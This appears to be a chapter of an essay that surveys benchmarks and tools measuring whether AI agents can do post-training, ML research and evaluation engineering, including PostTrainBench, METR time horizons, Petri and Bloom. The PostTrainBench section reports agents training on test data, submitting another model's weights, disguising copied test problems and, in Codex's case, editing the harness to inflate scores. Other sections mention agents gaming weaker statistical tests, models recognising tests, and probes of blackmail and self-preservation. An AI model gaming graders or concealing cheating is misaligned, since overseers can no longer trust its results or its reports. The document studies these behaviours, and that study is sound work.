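PostTrainBench is closer to what AI developers do. It tests post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. Rank and colleagues give an agent one of four small base models, one of seven target benchmarks, a single GPU, internet access and ten hours. The agent gets no starter code or training data. It may use any training method, but may not train on the test questions, change the test harness or submit someone else's model. The test harness then runs the trained model on the target benchmark, and a language model checks the agent's code for signs of cheating. If it finds any, the attempt gets the untrained model's score.

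In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a base model's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. It found a public dataset, wrote a training script and added a filter to remove any exercises that resembled the test. The first training run timed out after nearly six hours. The agent cut the data from about 200,000 examples to 20,000, trained again and found that the model would not load because a configuration file was missing. Once the agent had downloaded the file, the model scored 28.7%. The agent then trained once more on a larger sample, and the final score was 37.3%, up from zero. The run took nine hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees. Apart from the missing hypothesis, it closely followed the research engineer's cycle described in the first section.

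The overall score is a weighted average in which each target benchmark has a weight proportional to

1 / (official model's score − base model's score)

where the official model is the assistant that the base model's own developer released. Benchmarks on which professional post-training gains little therefore count for more. At launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 23.2%, against 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the official ones. The average hides a lot, as the scores by benchmark show (all in %):

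| Target benchmark | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | After training by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Python exercises (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
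| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The third column shows base models that were given a few worked examples in the prompt but no training. They scored about as well as they did after the best agent had trained them for ten hours. The exception is function calling, where a model has to produce a correctly formatted command for another program. This task carries only about 7% of the weight but accounts for the agent's entire lead over the simple prompt. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, and Rank and colleagues expect that fixing this alone could raise an agent's score to around 30%. Much of the early progress on PostTrainBench may therefore be what an evaluation engineer would call elicitation.

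Agents did beat professionals on some narrow targets. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google was building a general assistant, though, while the agent only had to optimize for one test. The result is still impressive because the agent had ten hours on one GPU, and official post-training takes thousands of GPU hours.

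The launch scores are already out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubled that within about six months. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) had run the benchmark with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) had listed several systems that raised scores by adding structure to the agent's workflow. RSI-Dojo generates many post-training tasks so that developers can train a model on records of agents attempting them. This is practical only because a program can score each attempt. Such training could make agents better at post-training without making them better at writing a grader.

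### Cheating on PostTrainBench

The agents knew the rules and often mentioned them in their notes, but some broke them anyway. An audit of the newer agents found 23 cases of contamination across five of them. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science benchmark, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted the official assistant. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in copied test problems, which made the copying harder to see.

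These penalties make the scores in the table harder to compare. Eight of Claude Opus 4.6's flags were for the Python exercises, and a flagged run gets the base model's score, so its 24.7% there may partly reflect penalties for cheating rather than poor training. Cheating that the judge missed would instead raise a score.

Reward hacking is also evidence of a skill that evaluation engineers need. Claude Opus 4.6 studied which test questions its model was failing and generated training data to match them, and Kimi K2.5 read the health benchmark's files to work out what its graders rewarded. An agent that can find a grader's weak points could presumably help someone strengthen it, but PostTrainBench doesn't test whether agents would do this when asked. In an early version, OpenAI's Codex agent edited the code of Inspect to inflate its own scores, and the benchmark's human makers rewrote the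 prompts and added the judge.

### The optimizer speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error as fast as possible. METR (2026) regards it as useful evidence because the work resembles real pretraining research and the record of past contributions gives a rough idea of how much human effort each gain took. One of these contributions, a method called Muon, has since been used to train large models such as Kimi K2. By April 2026, AI agents had made four recent contributions.

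Leading models were much worse at this a year earlier. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao and colleagues found that they struggled to reimplement speedups that people had published, even with detailed hints. According to Rank and colleagues, the best agents recovered only 46% of the human gain.

The company Prime Intellect has run agents on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Competitors may change the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's numbers during training, and a few related settings. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. The company's agents had made about 10,000 runs. One worry was that the agents relied too heavily on other people's published attempts.

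In August the company tried again on a larger scale, with 18 models, 153 attempts and no internet access. As Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* explains, each agent started from a training script that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, which closes

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 81.7%

of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6%, Kimi K3 52.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 35.9%. These are each model's best results rather than typical ones, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three attempts and continued the most promising. Claude Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap after one day and took 8.7 days to reach its final figure. RE-Bench found in its day that agents gained less than people from extra time, and that weakness has at least shrunk.

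For evaluation work, the most interesting part is how the better agents handled noise. Training runs with identical settings can end with slightly different errors because they start from different random seeds. Prime Intellect gave the agents an estimate of this variation that was slightly too large, whether deliberately or not. In 62 of about 100 attempts, the agent measured the variation itself, and most of the top results came from these attempts. In 42, the agent also discovered that repeating a run with the same seed changes the result a little, which it had not been told. This second kind of noise is much smaller, so an agent can compare two methods on the same seed and detect differences that would otherwise require many more runs.

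Weaker models abandoned ideas after a single bad run, or treated their own bugs as proof that an idea didn't work. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique this way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments, removed parts that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas after the rest of the method had changed. An evaluation engineer needs the same habits to put accurate error bars on a score or to find out why a score looks odd. I think this is the best benchmark evidence that skill carries over between the two jobs.

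Prime Intellect gave the agents the statistical test. To claim a record, an agent had to run a script that trained the model eight times on fixed seeds, and the average error had to fall below the target by a margin that chance alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. Prime Intellect wrote this rule after agents in earlier runs had abused the number of samples to pass a weaker test.

None of the attempts produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning changes all resembled published ones. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar result in a contest to train an image classifier quickly. Claude Fable 5 started training on small images and enlarged them later, a standard trick in other contests that nobody had published for this one. Tuning and recombining known ideas works well when the target is a fixed number, but it may not be enough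 for inventing a method. On that kind of task, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a best result of 15% of the human gain.

Agents also do well against published code outside machine learning. FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, takes 48 computer science papers, deletes the code for each paper's main contribution, and gives an agent five hours to write something better. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the original code on 28 of the 48 (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*). The agent has no internet access, so it can't look up the papers, but they may have been in the model's training data.

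### METR's time horizon

METR estimates time horizons with tasks from RE-Bench, a larger collection called HCAST and a set of short software problems, all of which programs can score automatically. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write it is

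p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A hypothetical model with h = 4 hours and b = 1 succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. For graders and other work that needs 98% reliability, the same curve gives a horizon of only about five minutes. If h were 40 hours, the 98% horizon would be about 49 minutes. These 98% horizons are calculated from the formula, not measured. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

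The formula has only two adjustable numbers, so it can produce odd results. Suppose a new model is better at very long tasks, and the best fit becomes h = 6 and b = 0.6. The 80% horizon then falls from an hour to about 36 minutes, even if the new model is no worse at short tasks. METR acknowledges this problem and would prefer a more flexible curve.

METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, the agent always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that retrying a failed task will probably work.

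The estimates for strong models are very uncertain. In January 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at five hours and 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under three hours to just over 12. A few weeks later it estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a very wide interval. The task set had 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

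METR then added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Changing the tasks can itself shift the estimates, so the rise from 14.5 hours to a week may partly reflect the new tasks. When METR last revised its tasks, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

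The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A plausible systematic error, however, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the time horizon also may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

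*How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the longer tasks in the original set were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning engineering, which developers deliberately train their models to do. This makes the time horizon a fair measure of machine learning engineering but a worse guide to work that developers don't train on. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. The people who receive evaluation engineers' work will also judge the whole result.

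### Who makes the grader

All of these tasks use the tools of evaluation engineering: Python, the command line, logs, and experiments to run and compare. An agent that can repair a broken training pipeline at the end of a ten-hour session can very likely repair a broken test harness too. But the agents are almost always given a finished grader, and building one is a central part of an evaluation engineer's job.

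| Benchmark | What the agent makes | Who chose the measure | Evaluation skill involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (Rust problem) | A scaffold | Benchmark makers | Elicitation |
| *MLE-bench* | Predictions | Competition organisers | Running experiments |
| CORE-Bench | A working copy of an experiment | Benchmark makers | Debugging someone else's code |
| PostTrainBench | Training data and a trained model | Benchmark makers | Keeping test data out of training |
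| Optimizer speedrun | A training method | Contest organisers | Estimating noise |
| FrontierML | A method or model | The agent during the work, the makers at the end | Choosing a measure |

Agents receive METR's tasks ready-made, but preparing and maintaining them takes a lot of work. In its January revision, METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. About a thousand evaluation runs should take a day, but METR says the process typically takes at least one to two weeks, because infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing and several people check the runs that look like reward hacking. The tasks don't test whether an agent can do this work itself, even if its time horizon on them is a week.

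FrontierML, a benchmark that the startup Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, partly tests the overlap between evaluation engineering and machine learning research engineering. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes 25 open research problems on which an agent has 12 hours and no access to the final grading criteria. The agent has to devise its own measures of progress and decide how far to trust them. Claude Fable 5.2 did best of five models, with an average normalised score of 0.523, and no model reached the high-performance level on any problem.

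The missing grader may explain why agents do worse on these problems than on the speedrun, which has one, but the problems are also different and probably harder. One is to train language models without backpropagation, the method that nearly all neural networks rely on. The final score is also for the method or model that the agent submits, so it is only indirect evidence of whether the agent chose a good measure. An agent could fail to find a good method despite a good measure, or get lucky with a poor one. To isolate the grader's effect, someone would have to run the same problems with and without the final grader visible. A large gap between the two scores would support the view that feedback quality matters more than shared skill.

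## Experiments in which agents write evaluations

In the benchmarks above, a grader that someone else had written nearly always scored the agents' work. A few experiments have instead asked agents to write the grader. These are the most direct tests of whether skill at machine learning engineering carries over to evaluation engineering, but the most thorough one used models about a year old.

### Twenty agents to evaluate

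In May 2026, Zhou, Woo and colleagues at Amazon Web Services published *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, which tests whether a coding assistant can write a working evaluation of someone else's agent. Its benchmark, AgentEvalBench, contains 20 agents, including a tic-tac-toe player, a hotel search agent, a medical document processor and a program that can reboot network switches. The agents average 957 lines of code, so most are small compared with commercial products.

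In the main experiment, each agent came with traces, which are machine-readable transcripts of it handling test scenarios. Someone had already chosen the tasks and run the agent, so the assistant had to decide what to measure and write the code to measure it. For each of the 20 agents, it worked from a generic requirement, which asked only for an evaluation based on the agent's code and traces, and from a specific one, which named a goal, such as measuring how well the hotel agent's results matched the requested location, dates and amenities. This made 40 evaluations for each model and method.

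The main measure, Eval@1, is the share of evaluations that run without errors and give a meaningful result the first time. Pass@1, the usual measure for generated code, covers only whether the code works. An evaluation can run without errors and still measure nothing, and Zhou and colleagues count these vacuous evaluations as failures. For example, an evaluation of the hotel agent might look for the agent's answers in the wrong part of the trace, find nothing and score every run zero. It might grade made-up answers instead of the recorded ones. Or it might copy the agent's answers into the answer key, which would give the agent full marks whatever it did.

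Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the evaluations in five ways (Eval@1, in %):

| Method | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, no tools | 15.0 | 17.5 |
| Coding assistant, agent's source code only | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| Coding assistant, source code and traces | 17.5 | 35.0 |
| Same, but planning before coding | 32.5 | 30.0 |
| EvalAgent (same, with written evaluation skills) | 62.5 | 65.0 |

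EvalAgent is Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, with a set of "evaluation skills": instructions for planning and coding an evaluation, templates and reusable code, and a tool that looks up the current documentation for software libraries.

The study reports that its system raised Eval@1 from 17.5% to 65%, and that removing the skills lowered it to 30%. The 17.5% baseline is a model that had to write everything in a single pass and couldn't open files or run its code, so the gain over it combines the benefit of being an agent with the benefit of the skills. The second comparison is fairer because the assistant without the skills had the same tools and also planned before coding. The 30% "execution success rate" that the study gives for plain coding assistants also comes from this second comparison.

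An assistant that saw only the source code did almost as well as EvalAgent, with 24 successes to EvalAgent's 26. Zhou and colleagues explain that this assistant didn't have to parse traces, and that some of its evaluations ran on stand-in data instead of the agent's real behaviour. By their definition those evaluations should have failed, so some vacuous ones were apparently counted as successes. With 40 evaluations, the 95% margin of error on EvalAgent's 65% is about 15 points. Chance could easily explain the difference of two successes, but not the drop to 30%.

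### How the plain assistants failed

The assistants without skills measured too many things. When Sonnet planned first and had only the generic requirement, it wrote 12 metrics per agent on average, many of them operational figures such as response times and token counts. These are easy to extract from a trace, but they don't measure whether the agent did its job.

They also wrote too much code. The planning assistant averaged 1,902 lines across almost nine files, compared with EvalAgent's 289 lines in two. For 11 of the 20 agents, it wrote a report generator that nothing ran. Planning seems to have encouraged this. When Claude Opus 4.5 compared Sonnet's evaluations in pairs, it usually preferred the ones written without a plan.

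The third failure, and the most worrying for anyone who relies on the scores, is that the assistants would plan a sensible way to grade an agent and then write code that did something much cruder. One 1,031-line plan for grading a career-advice agent called for an expert to rate the advice from 1 to 5, but the code checked whether certain keywords appeared.

The trip planner, for example, graded its itineraries by searching for matches to a fixed list of 30 action words. A sentence reporting that the museum was closed scored as well as a detailed plan for visiting it. An engineer who used this evaluation to choose between two versions of the planner would be choosing partly on vocabulary, and tuning the planner against the score would make it use more of the 30 words.

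EvalAgent instead asked a language model whether the itinerary contained destination research, local recommendations, restaurants and a day-by-day schedule with timings. This is much better, but it still only tests completeness, so a thorough itinerary full of invented restaurants could score well. Keyword matching still appeared in the evaluations for four of the 20 agents when Sonnet had the skills, compared with 15 when it planned without them.

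Another problem came from good programming habits. The planning assistant wrote a lot of code to handle errors, so its evaluations crashed less often. But when the evaluations couldn't read a trace's format, they often kept running and reported zeros. Continuing after an error is reasonable in most software, but in an evaluation a crash is better than a zero because someone will notice the crash.

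### What the written skills fixed

These results may mean that evaluation engineering requires knowledge beyond coding ability. Sonnet could write thousands of lines of organised Python, but its evaluations mostly failed. This counts against the third step of the argument for a shared schedule, which is that skill at one kind of engineering carries over to the other.

The other interpretation is that the missing knowledge is easy to supply. People wrote the skills once, in ordinary text and short code snippets, and the same model then succeeded about twice as often without further training. Each evaluation took around four minutes and cost about $2 in model fees. If a few pages of instructions can close most of a gap, the gap will probably not delay automation for long.

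The second reading fits the results better for the part of the job that Eval@1 measures. Much of the improvement came from the documentation tool. Without it, Sonnet's Eval@1 fell from 65% to 20%, below the 30% it scored with no skills at all. EvalAgent writes its evaluations with a software library called DeepEval, and Sonnet had learned outdated ways of connecting such libraries to a model. The procedural instructions and templates were therefore not enough to make the code run without current documentation.

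The remaining failures were similar. Nine of Sonnet's 14 failures with the skills came from a single DeepEval setting that requires code to run asynchronously, a problem an engineer would only have to fix once. Zhou and colleagues estimate that changing the setting would raise Eval@1 to 87.5%.

Shared code also helped with larger evaluations. When Zhou and colleagues asked Sonnet for exactly one metric, every method succeeded 50% to 60% of the time. With five metrics, the assistant that coded directly from traces fell to 30% and the planning assistant to 40%, while EvalAgent reached 65%. These figures are noisy, since each appears to cover only 20 agents. But if metrics failed independently, a method that succeeds 55% of the time with one metric would succeed only 5% of the time with five. Both assistants did better than that, so their metrics probably tended to fail together, for example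 when the code misread a trace.

It is harder to say whether the skills made the evaluations valid. Three engineers with experience of building agents compared EvalAgent's work with the planning assistant's, without knowing which was which. They preferred EvalAgent in 79.5% of comparisons and the planning assistant in 10%, and called the rest ties. They agreed with each other almost perfectly. However, their rubrics favoured concise work. For example, a plan could win for being at least 50 lines shorter than an equally complete one. EvalAgent was instructed to be brief, so the engineers' preference partly reflects that it followed this instruction.

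Claude Opus 4.5 made the same comparisons and picked the same overall winner as most of the experts in 39 of 40 cases. This is weak evidence that Opus is a good judge, because EvalAgent nearly always won. On the 200 judgements of individual criteria, Opus matched the experts 75% of the time, whereas always answering "EvalAgent" would have matched them about 80% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues had no independent evidence of how good the 20 agents were, so they compared the evaluations with each other. Deliberately adding faults to the agents would test validity more directly. For example, if the hotel agent were changed to ignore the dates in a request, a valid evaluation's score should fall, but a keyword count might not. Without such a test, the study shows that written skills can make a coding assistant competent at building evaluation code, but not how much they improve its judgement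 about what to measure.

Both models date from autumn 2025. Sonnet 4.5 was also weak at machine learning engineering, scoring less than half as much as Claude Opus 4.6 on PostTrainBench. The study therefore shows that these models needed help with evaluation, but not that evaluation skill lags behind engineering skill. Finding a lag would require testing several generations of models on both kinds of work. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but the stronger one scored at least 15 points higher with two of the methods and almost the same with the other three.

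Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six newer models 11 tasks from its own work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first. The leading models did best at coding and data analysis, and fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. An outdated manual wouldn't explain that pattern. Designing an informative experiment is similar to choosing what an evaluation should measure, so a newer model given the AWS tasks might write code that nearly always runs but still pick mediocre metrics.

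### Petri

Evaluations of behaviour test what a model tends to do, such as whether it flatters users or hides its mistakes. Anthropic says that building them by hand takes substantial engineering work, including setting up environments, writing test cases and implementing the scoring. For example, to test whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, an engineer might have to invent a company and fill its mailbox with convincing emails.

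Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, avoids most of this work by letting a language model make up the environment as it goes along. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description in plain language of the situation to explore. An "auditor" model reads it, makes a plan and starts a conversation with the target, the model under test. The auditor plays the user, invents tools for the target and makes up their outputs. If a conversation is unproductive, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. A third model then judges the transcript on several scales, such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and picks out the worst cases for people to read.

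According to Anthropic, Petri automates four steps of the manual process: building the environment, running the model, analysing the transcripts and combining the results. The researcher still chooses the hypothesis, designs the scenarios and revises them after seeing what happens, so this is what Marius Hobbhahn calls pipeline automation.

One of Petri's early findings shows why people still revise the scenarios. Some models, acting as agents in fictional companies, reported wrongdoing to outsiders. When the researchers changed one feature of the scenario at a time, some models still tried to report the company even though the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. This suggested that the models were partly following the pattern of a familiar story. From the first scenarios alone, a reader could have taken the reporting for a strong objection to harm.

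Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that when its developers work on seeds, they spend most of their time thinking up possible behaviours and scenarios. They then draft instructions, try them on a few models, read the transcripts and rewrite whatever the auditor misunderstood. As Amdahl's law would predict, coming up with a good idea for a test takes up more of the job now that the engineering is automated and running a test takes minutes.

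Petri 2.0 also tried to make the tests harder to recognise, since a model that knows it is in a test may behave better than usual. The developers rewrote many seeds and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo any implausible message. These changes lowered the rate at which Claude models remarked that they were in a test by a median of 47%. But they also created a new validity problem, which people noticed only when they read the transcripts. Several of the tested models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, which looked like better behaviour in the scores, but some had probably just missed the temptations, which now came later and among more mundane material.

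A later version, Petri 3.0, can test a model with the system prompt and scaffold it uses in deployment. Anthropic has handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, and UK AISI has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 ready-made seeds, so people can run an audit without writing their own, though it may not answer their question.

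### Bloom

Petri looks widely for odd behaviour. Bloom, a companion tool, measures how often a model shows one behaviour that the user has already chosen. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a process with four stages:

1. A model reads the user's description of the behaviour, along with any example transcripts, and works out what the user wants to measure.
2. It writes detailed scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
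3. It runs each scenario against the target, playing the user and simulating any tools.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

Bloom's main metric is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, including self-preservation and a model's bias toward its own work. They ran each test three times per model, with 100 conversations per run, for a total of 19,200 conversations. Conceiving, refining and generating the four evaluations took only a few days.

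The user still decides on the description of the behaviour, the examples, the length of the conversations and the models. These choices go into a configuration file, which the developers say should accompany any Bloom result. They describe checking a sample of the generated scenarios as the most hands-on part of the process.

To check the judge against people, the developers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores were closest to theirs in ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. Agreement was strongest at the two ends of the scale, which suits a measure that depends on a cutoff. The developers had adjusted the judge's instructions while looking at mistakes by Claude models, so the comparison with other companies' models was not quite fair. The 40 transcripts also covered 12 behaviours,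 and three or four transcripts per behaviour are too few to show that the judge is reliable for any one of them.

The developers also tested Bloom on cases with known answers. They instructed models to show ten odd traits, such as growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and checked whether Bloom scored these models higher than normal ones. It did for nine traits. The tenth was self-promotion, and when the developers read the transcripts, they found that the normal model promoted itself just as much, so Bloom may have been right about all ten.

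This was the planted-fault test that the AWS study lacked, but a fairly easy one. The same description defined both how the altered model should behave and what Bloom should look for. In practice, nobody can give Bloom an exact description of how a model will misbehave. In a harder test, one team would plant the trait and another, without seeing it, would describe the general kind of behaviour that worried them.

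Results also depended on which model did the testing. GPT-5 barely elicited the growing enthusiasm. The altered and normal models differed by about one point when it did the testing, compared with about six points with the other testers. In a test of political bias, Grok 4's scenarios leaned more toward the Democrats than the other models' did. When the developers changed how much reasoning the evaluating model did, several models changed places in the self-preference ranking, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly always the least biased. The choice of settings can therefore favour a particular model without anyone intending it.

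Bloom is less suitable for evaluations that must check whether an answer is right, whether code works or whether an agent finished a task. It also can't show what happens when an agent changes real files, because its files are imaginary. These limits exclude much of what evaluation engineers at METR do, and the broken training run in the first section could not be a Bloom scenario. Bloom made one kind of evaluation much easier to build, largely because it doesn't use the test environments that take a lot of software engineering to build.

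### Whether the judges can be trusted

Petri, Bloom and EvalAgent all use language models as graders. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), a study of how an auditor's context affects what it finds, had three models judge the same conversations. The judges' agreement can be measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| What the judges scored | Alpha for behaviour | Alpha for realism |
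|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Reward hacking | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Sycophancy | 0.75 | −0.04 |

The judges agreed fairly well about what the target had done, but hardly at all about whether the scenario was realistic. Realism is part of validity because a model may behave differently in a situation it doesn't believe is real. If judges can't agree on which scenario is more realistic, an agent trying to improve realism has no reliable score to improve, and people have to keep reading transcripts.

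People are not a perfect standard either. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) studied sycophancy in Google's Gemini models. Its human raters agreed moderately on whether a reply was sycophantic and poorly on how sycophantic it was. An AI judge never flagged a reply that the raters together considered acceptable, but it missed three of the nine they considered sycophantic. With so few replies, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. The raters were not independent of the study's author, who also withdrew an earlier and much higher figure for their agreement. An agent could easily reproduce this procedure, but noticing that the first agreement figure was wrong took more care.

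Some tools are checked for validity without human labels. The *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework* (SimpleAudit) sets three conditions: safe and unsafe models must get different scores, the differences must come mainly from the tested model rather than the auditor or judge, and scores must stabilize over repeated runs. In its own checks, scores settled to within about one point on a 100-point scale after ten runs, and the tested model accounted for about half of the variation. Petri met the same three conditions.

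Because an agent can run these checks on any new evaluation, they give evaluation work some of the automatic feedback that machine learning engineering already has. That should make evaluation work easier to automate. But an evaluation could meet all three conditions and still be mislabeled. If the unsafe models were both more deceptive and more willing to break rules, a test of rule-breaking would pass the checks even if it were labeled a test of deception.

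### How good are evaluations written by people?

Human engineers write flawed evaluations, so an agent doesn't have to write perfect ones to match them. Fernandez-Llorca (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 studies of benchmark problems and found biased datasets, poor documentation, contamination and failures to distinguish signal from noise. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book about benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

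Epoch AI began publishing reviews of individual benchmarks in October 2026 to provide consistent information about their quality. Stewart (2026) announced the project in an issue of *The Epoch Brief* that also reported that GPT-6 Astra had found a creative way to break one of Epoch's own benchmarks, which uses board games. About two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch had rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked enough published information to judge four others. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are, and a "flawed" benchmark may still be useful.

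Models can help people find such flaws. The Stanford AI Lab developed a method that looks for questions with unusual patterns of right and wrong answers across many models. If a strong model fails a question that weak ones get right, the answer key might be wrong. A language model reviews the suspicious questions before experts see them. Across nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions the method ranked as most suspicious were flawed. That figure doesn't measure how many flawed questions the method missed, but the experts wasted little time on sound ones. This part of evaluation engineering could be automated quite early, because an expert can confirm a wrong answer far more easily than find it among thousands of right ones.

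*Measuring what Matters* (2025) makes eight recommendations for valid benchmarks, and agents seem ready to follow some of them. Preparing for contamination, comparing models statistically and analysing errors are mostly data work, which recent models do best. Defining the ability to be measured, measuring only that ability and justifying the connection between the ability and the measurement are harder to delegate. The AWS assistants failed at this when they filled evaluations of trip planners and career advisers with token counts. Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, sees the same difference in people's work. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), he says there is a much clearer playbook for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks.

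None of this directly compares agents with people. Zhou and colleagues compared EvalAgent only with other automated methods, so nobody knows how often a human engineer's first attempt at evaluating the same 20 agents would have run and produced meaningful output, though the rate would certainly have been below 100%. Human engineers can also rerun their code, as could an agent. Most of EvalAgent's failures were crashes, which it could have seen and repaired if the measure had allowed a second run.

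People are more likely to find scoring errors in a published benchmark than in an evaluation that an agent writes for a single team, because many people use the benchmark and some of them eventually notice that a correct answer scored zero. A private evaluation that takes four minutes to write may influence a decision the same afternoon, and perhaps nobody will look at it again.

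## Experiments in which agents build scaffolds and elicit capabilities

An evaluation with good tasks and an accurate grader can still understate a model's capabilities if the scaffold limits its performance. Agents that build scaffolds or elicit capabilities usually have a score to improve, so they will probably learn these skills early if feedback determines the order in which agents learn skills.

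### Two settings that tripled a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules by trying things. A model scores higher if it needs fewer actions compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the benchmark's official scaffold. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), changing two settings raised this to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. The company estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

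The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages, including past moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning in the history and used compaction instead of dropping messages. Compaction summarises a long history so that the model can continue from the summary. OpenAI's models train with retained reasoning, and its products use both settings. The company published only the combined effect of the two changes, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

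OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later saw a similar effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that retains the model's reasoning and compacts long histories. The better result also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000. ARC Prize had kept its standard scaffold simple to make models' weaknesses easier to see and comparisons fairer. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, considers general-purpose settings like OpenAI's fair as long as testers disclose the settings and the cost.

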